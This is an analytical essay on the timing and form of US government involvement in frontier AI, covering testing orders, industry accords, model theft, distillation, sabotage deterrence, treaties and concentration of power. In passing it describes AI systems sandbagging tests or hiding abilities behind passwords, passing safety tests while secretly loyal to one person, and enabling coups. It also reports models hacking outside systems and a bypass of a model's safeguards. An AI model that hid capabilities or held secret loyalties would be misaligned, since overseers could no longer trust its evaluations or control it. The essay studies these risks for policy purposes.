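*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a one-page summary from the House Republican Policy Committee, makes the motive for the order clear. It warns that models can find unknown flaws, write working attacks and run complex operations with little human help. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order voluntary in form but says it creates significant institutions. Those institutions could help the government make testing compulsory more quickly later, because it would already have classified tests and people who know how to run them.

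The process would be a poor way to notice an intelligence explosion. Its tests measure only hacking, so a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. In practice, the two abilities may arrive together, since both depend heavily on writing code. The 30 days also come before a release, so a company that kept a model for its own researchers could speed up its work for months without the government ever getting access.

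Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helped design the process, was more worried about a biological threat than about hacking. He had told the *Wall Street Journal* in the spring that the "ultimate threat" was someone using AI to create something ten times worse than Covid. The June tests do not cover biology.

Outsiders also know little about how the process works. In a September 9 letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. They supported government review but objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access.

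### Commerce or the intelligence agencies?

In spring 2026, several parts of the government wanted to test AI models. The Commerce Department already had a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and was signing agreements with companies. The White House's cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state or local governments used them. The NSA had access to Mythos.

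The June order gave the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, the most important decision, which is whether a model qualifies. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency run the process together. They must consult the Commerce Department when designing it, but the order does not list Commerce among those the NSA director must consult about whether a model qualifies. Even the design role was a gain for Commerce, since BGR found that the White House added the commerce secretary as someone to consult only after the May draft.

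The choice affects how quickly security agencies could take charge later. If the NSA does the testing, its staff learn what the models can do and get to know the people who build them. If Commerce does it, the security agencies may have to do both during a crisis. But a voluntary process depends on companies' cooperation, and they may be more willing to show an unfinished model to a civilian standards office than to an intelligence agency.

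Trump left the argument unsettled in June. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its jobs included reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

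By December the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, was chairing the main body that deals with the AI companies. None of its three vice chairs came from the Commerce Department. One was Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei and then written the memo justifying the supply-chain label. Intelligence and defense officials therefore have a strong position on the body, but their use of it so far has been fairly mild.

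### The September accord and the December deadlines

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A series of safety failures at AI companies prompted the accord. The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

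Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it can't be enforced in court. The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as a one-page document that makes self-regulation Washington's official response. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations" but proposes none. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

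On the same day, Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The order changed official vocabulary but did not give anyone control over an AI model. It also makes the news harder to follow, because an official who mentions super intelligence may now mean any AI system, including a customer-service chatbot.

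The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met the six companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company then agreed that by December 31 it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to have met by then to review compliance.

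These promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet looked at anything. The companies will also set their own minimum standards. The auditors could still be useful, because an outside professional who has seen the evidence would give a government a better account of what is happening inside a company than the company itself would.

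### How the record compares with the forecasts

The table lists the main steps, with the event or concern that led to each.

| Date | Trigger | Who acted | What the government gained | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | General concern about powerful models | President Biden | Reports on safety tests and computing clusters | Yes, until January 2025 |
| November 2024 | Rivalry with China | A commission advising Congress | A recommendation | No |
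| February–March 2026 | Anthropic's limits on military use | Trump and the Defense Department | The exclusion of one supplier | Yes, but the courts disagree about its legality |
| Late April 2026 | The hacking ability of Mythos | White House | Influence over who could use one model | No |
| Early May 2026 | New models with strong hacking ability | Commerce Department | Testing of models from three companies | Only by agreement |
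| June 2, 2026 | Models' hacking ability | Trump, with the NSA in the main role | Up to 30 days of early access | No |
| September 29, 2026 | Safety failures at AI companies | White House | Promises of controls and audits | No |
| December 3, 2026 | Follow-up to the accord | The task force | Dates for those promises | No |

Aschenbrenner listed AI hacking among the events that might frighten Washington into a government project between late 2026 and 2028. In *AI 2027*, defense officials are shown Agent-2 in February 2027 and are most interested in its hacking ability. The White House made its request about Mythos in April 2026, roughly ten months earlier than that. AI was probably also less capable at the time of the request than in the scenario. OpenBrain's multiplier is 3 in February 2027, while METR's later assessment suggests Anthropic's was closer to 2.4 in October 2026, and there is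 no reason to think it was higher in April.

The forecasters were right about what would alarm officials, and if anything they expected it too late. They were less accurate about what would follow. The scare led to a request, a voluntary 30-day window and a promise by companies to police themselves, rather than the national project Aschenbrenner had predicted. That is closer to what Cheng and Katzke expected from soft nationalization, and to what the workshop participants who thought the government would prefer a supporting role had in mind.

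The safety failures in September also roughly resemble the whistleblower's warning in *AI 2027* that leads officials to join OpenBrain's committee. The *New York Times* published its real report on OpenAI more than a year before the date of the fictional one, on the same day that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". But OpenAI's models were far less capable than Agent-4, and officials might respond differently to the same news about an AI that does most of its developer's research.

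Two other predicted triggers have so far played little part. None of the steps followed the discovery of a foreign spy in an AI company, which Aschenbrenner had thought fairly likely to be important. None responded to faster AI research either, despite Anthropic's warning to investors around the start of November. A month later, the task force set dates concerning safety teams and auditors, but none specifically about how much research AI may do or who must be told. This supports the workshop participant who expected companies to pass AIR-10 without government attention.

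One administration's record over one year is a small sample, and this administration took office determined to leave AI companies alone. A different president might have done more after Mythos, or might have kept the 2023 order and already been receiving reports under it. Some of what the government does is classified, so the public record might look much the same even if security agencies had secretly begun to direct a company's training runs.

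### How quickly did the government react?

The government acted fastest when it tried to stop or limit something. It blacklisted Anthropic three days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and it asked the company to limit access to Mythos within weeks of learning what the model could do. The June order came about five weeks after that request, even with the postponement. It allowed another 60 days to build the tests and the framework, so officials planned to have a working process about three months after the request.

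Turning promises into rules took longer. The companies signed the accord on September 29 and have until January 31, four months later, to have minimum standards in place. At a multiplier of 2.4, a company makes about ten months of algorithmic progress in that time. At 10, it would make more than three years' worth. In that case, the standards could be out of date on the day they took effect, because they would have been written for models several generations old.

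The courts were slower still. Lin ruled exactly six months after the announcement in dispute, and the litigation was still unfinished more than three months after that. In a fast intelligence explosion, a company that challenged a government order in court would probably get a final ruling too late for it to matter. Much would then depend on whether a judge suspended the order in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit declined to do that for Anthropic in April, saying it would not lightly override the Pentagon during an active military conflict.

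Anthropic also did much to speed the government's reaction to Mythos. It recognized the danger, held the model back and disclosed its abilities, so officials did not have to discover them. A company that wanted to avoid attention could keep quiet about a model that mainly helped its own researchers. The government's reaction time would then include the time it took someone to notice, which made up most of the delay in the case of the atomic bomb.

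### Contract disputes as a trigger

Hegseth objected to a supplier having what he saw as a veto over the military. Most forecasts start from fear of what AI might do, but that fear does not explain his ultimatum, since he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. A dispute like this can happen without a breakthrough or any belief in superintelligence, as soon as the armed forces depend on a model and its developer wants to limit how they use it. The more capable the models become, the more each side has to lose by giving way.

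The dispute also shows that the government might turn to legal compulsion because a company refuses its terms for using a model, even if the company is eager to build it. Within about five months of first asking for new terms, the Pentagon was threatening to use the Defense Production Act. Participants in the IAPS workshop largely missed this motive. They thought legal compulsion unlikely, partly because companies already wanted to build AIR-10.

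Hegseth wanted to use Claude without restrictions and showed no interest in deciding when Anthropic trained its next model, so the threat should not be read as a first step toward a government-led project. When the company refused to lift the restrictions, he chose to stop buying from it. That left the Pentagon with less influence over a leading developer just before that developer produced the model the rest of the government most wanted to see.

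The government seems to have learned that it should not depend on a single company. In the spring it was drafting a memo telling agencies to use several AI providers, and the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies have a similar effect. This works well while several developers have models of roughly equal ability. If an intelligence explosion put one company far ahead, the Pentagon could no longer turn to a competitor when that company refused a request, and it would have much more reason to carry out the threat it made in February.

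## How does the start date change the contest with China?

The strongest argument for an early start is that China could steal America's best AI before the government protects it, and protecting it later would not undo the theft. But a visible government project might provoke China to build its own or to attack the American one, which is the strongest argument against starting early.

### What a thief would take

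Model weights and algorithmic secrets need different protection. The weights are a huge file on a known set of machines, so a company can keep them on an isolated network, disable most of the hardware's outside connections and inspect every device that comes near. These measures don't stop people from passing on algorithmic secrets. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that researchers at the frontier companies generally believe a single insight can make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. To protect such insights, a company has to control whom it hires, what each person knows and where they talk about it.

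Jeremie and Edouard Harris wrote the report for Gladstone AI, a firm that has advised the US government on AI security. They spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, former spies and special forces soldiers. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two security flaws at the company. One could give users access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights off the servers unnoticed. He said managers knew about both flaws and left them open for months.

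In November 2024, a group that included former special forces soldiers toured an AI data center. One of the soldiers thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could disable a key part of the $2 billion site, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Cheap additions to the building would block some versions of that attack. Other weaknesses will take years to fix. For example, a single Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the small chips that monitor server hardware, and a spy who controlled those chips would have a way into the servers.

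A security expert who works with frontier companies told Harris and Harris that reaching SL4, the second-highest level on RAND's scale, would take at least a year and a half to two years and a massive investment. Moving from SL4 to SL5, the top level, would almost certainly require new data centers. By the expert's SL4 estimate, a company that wanted SL4 security by July 2027 had to start between July 2025 and January 2026. A company that started in December 2026 would finish in the second half of 2028, after the superhuman AI researcher that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues expect in 2027. The estimate comes from one unnamed person describing conditions in early 2025, and emergency funding might shorten the work. But the company starting in December 2026 would finish by the end of 2027 only if the estimate were at least six months too long.

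Security added after a theft protects only the next model. Harris and Harris argue that once a rival has the weights, the developer's lead in training falls to zero or below, because the rival also has its own discoveries and still has the money it would have spent on training. This is a little too strong because, as they acknowledge, a country with more chips can run more copies of the same model and let each one work for longer. In *AI 2027*, stealing Agent-2 brings China much closer to the United States, but six months later DeepCent has an AI R&D multiplier of 10 and OpenBrain has 25.

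### Does an early theft matter?

An early theft arguably does little harm, because models go out of date quickly and would do so even faster during an intelligence explosion. If a company made algorithmic progress at 25 times the normal pace and a thief at 10 times, the company would pull ahead by 15 months of normal progress every month, even if both began with the same model. A model stolen two years before AI can do research is therefore worth much less to a rival than one stolen just as AI gains that ability.

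Methods stay useful longer than models, because a more efficient way of training also works for the next model. Spies can also stay in place for years. Harris and Harris assume that by April 2025 China knew every algorithmic secret the American companies had, but they say this is a bad reason to let it have new ones. That advice is sound even if the assumption is wrong. It may be wrong because it relies heavily on the judgment of unnamed former officials, and Harris and Harris blacked out much of the supporting detail. They do cite some public cases, including a former Google engineer who stole AI secrets for Chinese firms.

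The risk of theft is therefore a good reason for a government to begin security work years before AI can do most research, mainly so that the defenses are ready by then. It is a much weaker reason to take charge of training that early.

### Could the state protect several companies?

Security may not require a single national project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar suggest that the US government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it and let them work out how. The companies would have enormous commercial reasons to comply. New security technology might also make protection affordable for all of them.

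A single project would have fewer systems to defend and probably the best help the government could offer. But it would also be a more tempting target, so China might attack it harder and earlier, leaving less time to put defenses in place. And if the project became larger than the separate companies combined, it would have more people and buildings to watch. Davidson and Hadshar think the weights would be harder to steal from one project, but that China would try harder to steal them, and they do not know which effect would be larger. They are more confident that centralizing would keep weights away from weaker thieves, who could not respond with as large an effort.

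Although Harris and Harris wrote about how to secure a national project, many of their remedies would work without one. They want the government to brief AI companies regularly on foreign threats, the NSA to help every frontier company improve its defenses, and public money to fund tools that make secure research less tedious. All of this could begin long before the government directed any training.

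Voluntary help may not be enough. Another former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders did not much care about weak security, because the government would punish them lightly at most, whereas they would lose their power if they fell behind in the race. If he is right, a government that leaves the companies separate would still need rules with serious penalties.

Strict rules could also slow American researchers, and Harris and Harris admit that America could lose its lead that way just as it could through theft. A senior researcher at one frontier company told them that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad and that many were Chinese citizens. Chinese intelligence pressures such people through relatives in China, so a security agency would want to vet them closely and might exclude some who had done nothing wrong. An early start would at least give officials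 time to vet people individually. In an emergency, they might exclude everyone with family in China and lose much of the expertise the project needed.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also learn from a model without touching its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, have done this since at least late 2024 with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. (CISA is the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.)

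The three agencies describe millions of requests that the companies allegedly sent through cloud providers and through resellers that hide who is asking. Teams of developers also shared subscriptions bought in bulk. When one route closed, their software switched to another. The agencies say that distillation was core to the companies' development strategy and made training a frontier model much quicker and cheaper.

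Guards and isolated networks don't stop distillation, because distillers question the model through the same service that paying customers use. Developers can check who their customers are, look for suspicious patterns and hide the model's reasoning, but a determined distiller can imitate an ordinary customer. Distillation therefore weakens the case for spending heavily on security for models sold to the public.

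However, distillation works only on a model that outsiders can use. If a company kept its best AI research model for internal use, China could not query it and would have to steal the weights or the methods. During an intelligence explosion, companies might well keep their best models to themselves for months. Physical security would matter most during that period because distillation would be least useful.

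Distillation probably doesn't fully explain China's progress. Harris and Harris credit DeepSeek with developing and publishing three fairly simple techniques that made its use of computing power more than ten times as efficient. The agencies acknowledge that distillation can be a legitimate and useful research technique.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that China would not wait quietly for an American project to succeed. They expect a standoff that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself. Their reasoning goes as follows:

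1. A country that had the only superintelligence might be able to find every enemy submarine and missile launcher, or shoot down any missile, and so escape nuclear retaliation.
2. Its rivals would be in danger whether or not it kept control of the AI. If it did, it could dominate them, and if it did not, the AI might threaten everyone.
3. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, and they have many ways to do it.
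4. The country could not reliably protect the project, so it would expect sabotage before the work was finished.
5. Knowing this, no country would openly try to get superintelligence first.

A rival would escalate in steps, starting by spying on the developer's messages and staff. It could then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, which a developer might mistake for bad luck because training runs often go wrong anyway. The next steps are open cyberattacks on power and cooling, then missile strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A buried data center would have some protection against missiles, but Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that it would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. It would also remain exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. Harris and Harris's data center visit supports the claim that sabotage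 is cheap, although an attacker would have to disable many sites to stop an entire industry.

On this view, an early national project is especially dangerous. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine the government using the Defense Production Act to send chips to a compound in the desert, where a rival could watch the construction by satellite and sabotage the site before it opened. They think this would typically lead to extreme escalation. A project that started later would be exposed for a shorter time, but it would have worse defenses, and its rivals would have more reason to panic.

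Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China or the United States would attack the other over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and a missile strike on a nuclear power would be an enormous risk when the research looks harmless. But Rendall et al. think an attack would become much more likely if a rival could see that an intelligence explosion was underway. If they are right, a government project that began years before the explosion would probably provoke spying and competition, while one that began in the middle of it could provoke a war.

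Deterrence also depends on China noticing a speed-up in time. One participant in the IAPS workshop feared that even the American government might miss a tenfold speed-up inside an American company. If so, China could miss it too.

Better security would make this worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that a standoff based on sabotage needs security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see in and interfere. SL5 is meant to keep those governments out. A government that adopted SL5 to prevent theft would therefore remove a possible restraint on both countries, and China might see the new defenses as preparation for a bid to dominate it.

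### The argument that a race defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the usual reasons for racing but argues that they are reasons not to race. (Corin Katzke also co-wrote the argument for soft nationalization.) People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect themselves. If both are true, China will see an American project as a threat to its survival.

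If China can steal the project's results, it will keep pace and the project will gain the United States little. If security is good enough to prevent theft, China has a reason to attack before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out of this dilemma and find a problem with each. China might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then the United States need not race against it. The project might stay secret, but huge data centers and their power supply are hard to hide. Or China might not attack because it thinks it can win the race, but then the race is close and the United States has no spare months for safety.

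The argument works well against someone who is certain of both assumptions. It is weaker against a government that only thinks a decisive advantage is possible and wants to guard against China getting it first. Such a government might also believe that China will recognize the danger too late to do much about it.

Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China would both prefer that neither raced, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with numbers for how much each side values each outcome. In each pair, the American value comes first.

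| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **The US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by doing the same and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Let p be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

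But the result depends heavily on assigning a value of 0 to holding back while the rival builds superintelligence. By their own assumptions, a country in that position would be at the rival's mercy, which is about the worst thing that can happen to a state. If that outcome is worth −50 instead, the United States should hold back only if it is at least 86% sure that China will. Both countries would still prefer an agreement, but they would need very good inspections to rely on it.

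In another example, monitoring could change the decision to build a superintelligence. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If inspections reduced the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5%, the same reasoning would lead it to stop.

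### Would one project lengthen the American lead?

Supporters of centralization expect it to make the race less dangerous by giving the United States a longer lead. If the companies pooled their chips, they could reach each stage of AI sooner and then have time to pause at the most dangerous one. Davidson and Hadshar accept this logic but doubt that the lead would grow.

If the US government merged its AI companies into one project, China might respond by merging its own, and might do it faster. A large government project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several competing companies. China might also try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China could find it politically hard to stop and use its lead to work on safety.

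Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China. Pooling chips gains it three months, and merging Chinese companies gains China four. The American lead falls to five months, and both countries are now moving faster. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a bigger American effort can leave America with less time. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralization would speed China up and intensify the race, though they call their work a rough note and think the overall effect is very uncertain.

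The start date would probably affect the balance between the United States and China. China would have time to follow if the United States merged its companies several years before the explosion, but much less if the merger came in the last few months, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. A late merger has to go smoothly, though, because a lawsuit or a walkout by researchers could use up the time gained.

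The effect of the start date depends on what China is already doing. Harris and Harris thought in 2025 that the race had begun, citing a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI (about $137 billion at market exchange rates) as a possible first step toward a nationally coordinated effort. Rendall and his co-authors disagreed in October 2026. They saw no clear public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they said neither country had the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race. They blamed much of the talk of a race on Americans, particularly in the technology industry. If they are right, an early American project could prompt China to start racing.

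The other evidence on the Chinese state is thin but supports the same conclusion. The American security agencies said the distillation was "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered it. By summer 2026 China had not merged its AI companies, whereas in *AI 2027* it does. Beijing seems to support and monitor the industry without directing a unified push for superintelligence. But the public evidence would look much the same if China had a secret project, so American officials could reasonably want better intelligence before relying on this conclusion.

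The size of the American lead is uncertain too. President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else. Comparing released models cannot establish how far ahead, because companies in both countries may have better unreleased ones. MIRI's agenda adds that a developer could train a model to do badly on tests or to reveal some abilities only to people with a password. A government that plans to use a six-month lead for a pause should therefore first find out whether its lead is that long.

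### Which start dates leave time for a treaty?

MIRI's team would prefer that nobody raced. They want governments to build and eventually use an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Frontier development would then stay halted until researchers could show it was safe to continue, which might take decades. The team compared this with three other futures and rated the risks of each.

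| Future | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Little government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Standoff based on sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are the team's own judgments, and they favor a halt from the outset. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the low ratings apply to a halt that countries have agreed on and can enforce. The team lists as a drawback that a halt would be hard to implement, but the ratings leave out the danger of a failed attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors think failure is likely because armies want many of the capabilities that a halt would forbid and each side would suspect the other of cheating.

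A national project could also make a later halt easier. MIRI's team points out that a government would have one project to stop instead of several competing companies, and that the project could switch to building the technology for enforcing a halt. Davidson and Hadshar's worry about the politics of stopping applies here, because a project whose leaders had promised to beat China would need a different purpose and perhaps different leaders.

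Whether there is time depends mainly on inspections. Katzke and Futerman think countries could already detect a large project by using satellites to spot its data centers, and that whistleblowers and outside auditors could fill some of the gaps. Chips that report how they are used would be more reliable, but Harris and Harris say this technology does not yet exist and would normally take years to develop.

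Better algorithms would make cheating easier. Suppose each year of algorithmic progress halves the number of chips needed to build a dangerous model. At a multiplier of 10, six months would bring five years of progress, and a developer would need only 1/32 as many chips. Inspectors who had planned to watch a few enormous sites would have to find hundreds of small ones. A treaty is therefore much easier to enforce if countries sign it before the speed-up.

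If a treaty took two years to negotiate and put into effect, one whose talks began in December 2026 would take effect in December 2028. On the AI Futures Project's current forecasts, that is probably after a superhuman AI researcher arrives, though it could still be before superintelligence. Slower forecasts would leave time to spare. A government that waited for an intelligence explosion before starting talks would almost certainly be too late for anything beyond an emergency agreement.

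MIRI's team suggests that a short pause could begin in the United States, where most frontier development happens, while diplomats work on a lasting agreement. But the US government would first have to gain the power to stop training runs. The United States could also pause only for about as long as its lead over China lasted, so any theft that narrowed the lead would leave less time for talks.

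## How does the start date change who controls the AI and how carefully it is built?

If the government steps in late, the heads of AI companies may already be too powerful to control, but stepping in early may give the president the same kind of power. An early start also leaves more time to build safeguards, though security agencies may shut out many of the people who could tell them whether those safeguards work.

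### What a late start gives the companies

Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose orders it will follow when its written rules are unclear. In a private company, it would normally follow the board or the chief executive. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that if a large intelligence explosion turned the AGI into superintelligence before anyone caught up, the company might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm foreign militaries and stop others from building a superintelligence. Forethought calls this speculative but thinks nobody can rule it out yet.

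Directors and shareholders would be a weak check on a chief executive in that position. Corporate governance exists to run businesses, and nobody has tested whether it can restrain political power. The chief executive might outwit the board, bring it into the scheme, or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, the company's largest shareholders would have the final say over everyone else.

The government's main protection against a private company is that it starts out much stronger. It can monitor the company and take it over by force, so Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world. But this protection lasts only as long as the government remains stronger.

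Some evidence suggests that the government had already lost part of its advantage over AI companies by mid-2026. According to KIRO 7, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on June 11 that Anthropic's Mythos model had needed only hours to break into "almost all" of the government's classified systems. He attributed this to the head of the NSA. His account was second-hand and described a test run through an Anthropic program for securing important software. A company that can break into networks in a test is still far from able to defy an army. But officials planning to take over such a company could no longer assume that a plan kept on their own networks would stay secret.

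A chief executive who wanted to defy the government would also need employees to go along. In *AI 2027*, staff protests make the White House back down from replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, and staff could use the same power against him. Once AI does most of the research, the company can carry on without them, so their threat to resign loses its force at about the time they would have most reason to make it.

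Forethought's 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this reasoning to whole governments. A coup usually needs the help of many people, any of whom might refuse or expose the plan. AI could remove that obstacle in three ways, each of which could work for the head of a company or a state.

| Mechanism | Head of a company | Head of a state |
|---|---|---|
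| AI replaces people who might refuse an order | Staff can no longer stop a project by resigning | Soldiers and officials give way to AI that obeys one leader |
| AI passes its safety tests but is secretly loyal to one person | The company builds the loyalty into AI that the military later buys | A government project builds it in, and no rival developer is there to find it |
| A few people have exclusive access to the best AI | The company keeps its best model and gives the government an older one | The president's staff have the model, but Congress and the courts do not |

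All three become easier for a company as an intelligence explosion goes on, because the company needs fewer people each month, sells more AI to the government, and may get further ahead of what outsiders can use. Secret loyalties are a particular problem for a government that starts late, because seizing the company would not remove them. The government would own an AI that still obeyed the company's former chief executive, and the people best able to detect this would be those who built it.

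### What an early start gives the president

In their 2024 note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar argue that merging the companies into one project would concentrate power even if everyone involved meant well. Rival developers have the expertise to notice each other's wrongdoing and commercial reasons to expose it. They also have to sell their best models to keep up with each other, which gives the rest of society access to advanced AI. A single project would face neither pressure. It would probably also work more closely with the White House, because a president has limited time and could give far more of it to one project than to each of several.

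The Manhattan Project shows how little the rest of a government may know about such work. Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of leaders in Congress knew it existed. Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until Roosevelt died and he became president. Huge data centers would make an AI project much harder to hide, but Congress could know where every one of them was and still not know what instructions the AI had.

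Rules could limit this power. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the project might do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. The law could also forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. They worry that a government could drop these policies, whereas companies must keep competing to stay in business. They had not seen a plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring the rules.

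Their best guess is that centralization is "probably net bad" because of this concentration of power, but they say the overall effect is very unclear. They could be wrong if only a single project could be made secure, if regulation failed to slow a race between American companies, or if someone designed much better checks. The conclusion also depends on how dangerous the AI is. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimate. Someone who thought it was 50% might accept a much greater risk of dictatorship in exchange for a small improvement in safety.

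Forethought's 2026 note gives some support to Aschenbrenner's view that if a government takeover is inevitable, it should come early. The note predicts that a government would step in if a private company were about to build AGI first, and that the resulting project would be "set up in haste" and without other countries. It favors a project led by several democracies from the beginning, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could object. But it considers only the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a world government, and does not claim that a government-led project is best overall.

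Davidson and Hadshar accept that if centralization were inevitable, early would be better than late, but they do not think it is inevitable. They propose ways to stop one company from getting too far ahead without merging it with its rivals. Regulators could oversee how the company trains and uses AI, and require it to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. They could also require it to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best, counting better algorithms as well as more chips. Selling weights would give spies more places to steal them from, although the stolen models would be well behind the best.

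None of these measures would help much if the government waited until one company was far ahead. By then there might be no serious competitors left to buy the weights. A takeover at that point would transfer the company's monopoly to the president without spreading power more widely. Stepping in early and keeping several developers in business could leave power less concentrated than seizing the dominant developer later.

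### How bargaining power shifts

For now, AI companies need a lot from the government, including electricity, building permits, protection from foreign spies, and perhaps tax breaks or relief from antitrust law. The AI Now Institute, which criticizes the industry, describes companies asking for ambitious and unconditional support for new infrastructure on the grounds that America must build AGI before China does. The government could demand inspections or better security in return for each permit, but if it believes it has to beat China, it will find it hard to refuse a power plant to the company most likely to get there first.

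That leverage shrinks once the data centers are running, while the government's needs grow. In August 2026 an NSA official said the agency was having many conversations with industry, especially the companies that build frontier models (Defense One, 2026). According to the article, access could mean using a model on the company's own service, running a version inside government systems, or getting it for security tests. In a dispute, a company can cut off its own service but cannot easily take back a copy that the government already has.

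The government can hurt itself by using force on an AI company, as it did in June. After someone found a way around a model's safeguards, the government ordered Anthropic to limit Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to US citizens. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that they stayed off for 18 days. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed its limits, according to a Defense One headline.

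A takeover would be more disruptive than that. If lawsuits and resignations stopped a company's research for two months, the country would lose four months of algorithmic progress at an AI R&D multiplier of 2, and 50 months at a multiplier of 25. As the multiplier rose, a government afraid of falling behind China would therefore concede more to avoid a fight, and the company could ask for more in return for cooperating. It might want to keep its executives in charge, or get legal immunity and a promise that no rival would receive the same support.

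The danger of leaving the company alone also grows. If its leaders ask for too much, or if the president decides that the company will soon be too strong to seize, force starts to look like the better choice. Each side would also have trouble judging what the other would accept, because the company would know far more about its models and the government far more about its own plans. A late takeover could therefore go to either extreme, since the government might accept formal control on terms that leave the same people in charge, or it might send in armed officers and lose many of the staff who know how the AI works.

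Political pressure could push the government toward seizing an AI company. Bostrom thinks AI companies may be more exposed to seizure than defense contractors, which protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in important political districts. An AI company could make enormous profits from an intelligence explosion while employing few people and being blamed for mass layoffs. It could warn that a takeover would help China, but it might otherwise have little political support.

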